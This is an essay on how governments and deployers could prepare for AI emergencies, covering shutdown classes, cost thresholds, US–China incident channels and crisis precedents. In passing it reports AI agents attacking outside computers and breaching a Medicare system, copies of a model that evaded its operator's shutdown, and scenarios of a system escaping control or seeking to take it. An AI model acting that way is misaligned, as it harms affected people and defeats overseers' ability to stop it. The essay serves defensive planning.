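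The measures fall into three classes by severity. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data centre. Class 1 shuts down groups of data centres or parts of the network, and class 2 cuts off power and production over wide areas. Gruetzemacher's example of a class 0 incident, published in May, is an agent that attacks outside computers from a data centre until its operator ends the run. It closely resembles what OpenAI's agents did in July. The Sunday case would probably need class 1 measures.

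| Proposal | Who would act | With what authority | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Developers contain; governments set criteria and coordinate | Mainly existing powers, perhaps with compulsory reporting | As soon as a threshold is crossed, once thresholds exist |
| Wasil and colleagues | A federal emergency unit | To forecast, coordinate and alert | Within hours, if the hotline and triggers work |
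| Egan and colleagues | CISA, other agencies and companies together | Existing powers, with further policies drafted in advance | As fast as practised contacts allow |
| Gruetzemacher | Software in accidents; political leaders in adversarial cases | Regulators' powers for circuit-breakers; national security powers for harsher steps | At once for software; after verification for leaders |

The proposals mostly complement each other, and the first three are cheap enough to carry out together. All of them are weakest on who may order a company to switch off its machines when that company did not build the system.

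### Making a shutdown survivable

Gruetzemacher thinks leaders may hesitate to order a drastic shutdown because it would interrupt food, medicine and power. If a country has prepared to cope with these interruptions, the shutdown does less harm and leaders are more likely to authorise it in time. Preparing food supplies would therefore reduce the risk from AI without changing the AI systems.

The break-even rule for stopping a single company's system also applies to a national network shutdown. Suppose an uncontrolled system would do $5 trillion of harm, and a shutdown would prevent all of it. Without preparation, the shutdown costs $300 billion, so it is worthwhile if the probability of an uncontrolled system is above 6%. If preparation cuts the cost to $100 billion, the threshold falls to 2%. Leaders who thought the probability was 4% should therefore order the shutdown only if their country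 had prepared.

Leaders are unlikely to be certain that a shutdown is needed, and a less disruptive shutdown is easier to justify on weak evidence. Gruetzemacher would require very high confidence before any class 2 shutdown, but he concedes that nobody may be able to reach that confidence quickly.

The argument depends on the shutdown working. If copies of the system survived abroad and the shutdown prevented only half of the harm, the thresholds would double to 12% and 4%, and the prepared country would only break even. Gruetzemacher lists the lack of international coordination among the main limitations of his framework. A lower threshold also means more false alarms. At a probability of 4%, 24 out of 25 shutdowns would be unnecessary. Each would cost $100 billion, and the public might stop supporting shutdowns after the second.

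Gruetzemacher also suggests setting the threshold for each class of measure by the damage the measure itself would cause. That is a reasonable guide to scale, but leaders who waited for an incident to do that much damage would often act too late, so they need to estimate the harm they can still prevent.

A small-scale precedent suggests that leaders' willingness to act depends on more than preparation. In October 2019 the Californian utility PG&E cut power to more than two million people because high winds might have brought down its lines and started fires. Many customers were badly prepared, but PG&E went ahead, presumably in part because liability for earlier fires had driven it into bankruptcy. It later divided its grid into smaller sections so that it could cut off fewer people at a time. Clear authority and the prospect of blame for doing nothing may therefore matter as much as food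 stocks in making leaders willing to act, and being able to shut down a small area directly reduces the harm.

In a footnote, Gruetzemacher limits the benefit to adversarial cases, because automatic circuit-breakers need no authorisation during an incident. He may be conceding too much. Someone still has to approve installing the circuit-breakers and decide how easily they trip, and that person will be bolder if a false alarm does little damage.

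The argument seems sound for class 1 measures, where preparation could plausibly limit a disaster to a week of financial losses. It is much less convincing for class 2, because cutting power over wide areas could endanger billions of people, and Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on the existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe. He also claims that preparations would deter an AI system from trying to take control, but this assumes that the system plans strategically and believes the threat.

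### What the United States and China have

In the United States, CISA and the AI centres at NIST and the National Security Agency would receive reports of a crisis, but this role does not give them the power to stop a model. The kill-switch bill would create such a power, but it was still a proposal in late October.

In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (October 2026), Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is designing ways to report them, but it isn't a regulator. NIST's AI centre is also short of money. It has $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AISI, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

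China has included AI in its general emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as risks to monitor and prevent. Chinese emergency law divides a response into prevention, early warning, rescue and reconstruction. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued a guide that applies these phases to generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

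Officials in Beijing can thus fit an AI emergency into an established chain of command more easily than officials in Washington can. But Zhang and colleagues say Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security problems, and that preparations for catastrophe remain underdeveloped. They want developers to test models for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to how they will respond if they find any. These measures, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, are meant to prevent a crisis and would do little for people already dealing with one. Lee and Hedlin add that China divides oversight among several ministries and has no specialised AI safety agency like NIST's centre. In an unfamiliar emergency, officials there might lose time deciding which ministry's experts to believe.

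### A line between Washington and Beijing

At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House said a wider dialogue on AI would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China had begun the dialogue. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) still described the incident channel as a plan. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

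The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese summary included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this point. After two months, the channel had political support, but neither government had publicly described how it would work.

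Lee and Hedlin think a more basic problem is that AI companies don't give either government the information the channel would carry. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had a record of the breach for at least 29 days before it told Australia. If its agent had instead broken into a Chinese ministry, Washington could have warned Beijing during those weeks only if OpenAI had told Washington.

A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A line between technical staff, tested every week with a harmless message, might be easier to keep open than one between ministers. Even with such a line, each government would have to decide how much to reveal about a model that its rival would like to copy.

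### When crises produce new rules

Some people expect governments to make better arrangements only after a serious AI crisis. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, tested this idea for Chatham House by comparing three earlier crises:

| Crisis | What helped or hindered | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis of 2007–08 | All major economies suffered; central banks and finance ministries had the power and expertise to act | Stricter banking rules and a new international board to watch for risks |
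| WannaCry, 2017 | Technical experts cooperated informally; no international body had jurisdiction | Better crisis arrangements in Britain, but few international rules |
| COVID-19 | Governments disputed the origin and blamed each other; the World Health Organization could not enforce its advice | Little durable international machinery |

Chatham House concludes from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when its cause is clear, all the major powers suffer equally, trusted experts are involved, and institutions able to act already exist. New rules aren't necessarily fair, since poorer countries had little say in those that followed the financial crisis.

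Three cases are too few to establish four conditions, especially when the researchers derived the conditions from those same cases. Chernobyl doesn't fit the conditions neatly, because it harmed the Soviet Union and its neighbours far more than the United States, yet countries adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months. Chernobyl does fit the condition about institutions, because the International Atomic Energy Agency gave countries a place to negotiate.

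Experts and existing agencies have so far responded to the incidents of 2026 much as they did to WannaCry. NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published practices within three months of the Hugging Face disclosure. The resulting measures are mostly voluntary and national. In a larger AI crisis, governments might well dispute whose model was responsible and whether somebody had told it to attack, which would make the response more like the one to COVID-19.

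Chatham House recommends preparing agreements before a crisis. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of greenhouse gases and had existed in draft for years before governments were ready to adopt it. It also proposes rapid-response teams drawn from allied countries' AI safety institutes, which already work together on testing. Such teams are more realistic than a new world agency, though they could do little about copies of an AI system running in a country outside the alliance.

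### The case against planning for this

Sceptics can reasonably say that nobody has seen an AI system escape everyone's control. The worst incident of 2026 ended when one company turned off its machines. Much of the evidence for greater dangers comes from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Egan and colleagues favour preparation but warn against basing policies solely on speculative fears.

Wasil and colleagues reply that governments prepare for plausible threats as well as certain ones. This is true, but governments still have to decide how much to spend. Suppose a hotline and regular drills cost $20 million a year and would reduce the damage from a $100 billion crisis by 5%, or $5 billion. They pay for themselves if the chance of such a crisis is above 0.4% a year. A food programme that cost $2 billion a year and would save $20 billion in a crisis pays for itself only if the chance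 is above 10% a year. Few people would put the chance of such a crisis from AI alone that high, but food reserves would also help after a war or a volcanic eruption. Speculative scenarios can therefore be enough to justify cheap preparations, but expensive ones need other benefits too.

The danger of abuse is better documented. In January 2011 Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet access for about five days during mass protests. A law that lets officials shut down networks to contain an AI system would give a government with similar aims an excuse to do the same. The government could also use the law against a company that had displeased it.

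Chatham House wants emergency powers to depend on triggers defined in advance and to remain subject to courts and public scrutiny. But a court may take days to consider an order that has to work within minutes. An order that expired after 72 hours unless a judge extended it would allow both fast action and court review. The kill-switch bill has a weaker safeguard, since a company must ask the same official who issued the order to reconsider it. Having no law doesn't prevent abuse either, because officials in an emergency will use whatever other power they can find, as the US government did with a trade rule in the case of Fable 5.

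Countries already have plans for cyberattacks and disasters, and these largely cover the consequences of an AI crisis. A hospital without power needs generators whatever caused the blackout, and Chatham House's cases suggest that existing institutions work better than improvised ones. Existing plans are less useful for dealing with the cause. Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient against a system that escapes human control. Responders would also have to find every copy of a model, which OpenAI failed to do on its own machines in July.

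Existing organisations may also lack links to one another. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that no international body is responsible for coordinating responses to AI incidents. It compares this with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, when scientists at the Pacific warning centre in Hawaii detected the earthquake but had hardly anyone to call in the countries around the Indian Ocean. Adding AI contacts, thresholds and exercises to existing plans would fill most of this gap at little cost.

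### What a deployer needs for a public response

In a national emergency, officials would need deployers to do things that only deployers can do, and would probably ask all of them at once. The regional bank that uses a purchased agent to settle card disputes should be able to answer these questions within an hour:

| What officials may ask | What the bank needs |
|---|---|
| Do you use this model, and where? | An inventory searchable by model, including models inside other companies' software |
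| Can you disconnect it now? | Access keys that the bank can revoke itself, and a stop it has tested |
| What has it done? | Logs that the agent can't alter, with legal approval to share them |
| Which services can't stop? | A list of services ranked by how long customers can manage without each |

ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's May workshop stressed keeping detailed records of models, agents, infrastructure and outside dependencies. Many deployers would find it hardest to identify the models they use, because a supplier may have built one into its product without saying so prominently.

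The bank also needs a way to check that an order to shut down is genuine. Otherwise, a criminal could shut down its services with a convincing email. The bank should keep telephone numbers for officials and suppliers on paper and know how to reach them if the network is down.

The bank's fallback has to work when every other bank needs one too, so it could not borrow clerks from its competitors. With only its own six trained clerks, the bank falls 240 disputes further behind each day, which it can sustain for about five days. If a government order kept the agent off for 18 days, the length of the Fable 5 suspension, the backlog would reach 4,320 disputes and take 36 days to clear at 120 a day. The bank should give its regulator these figures in advance, because officials deciding how long a shutdown can last will need to know how long banks can manage without their agents.
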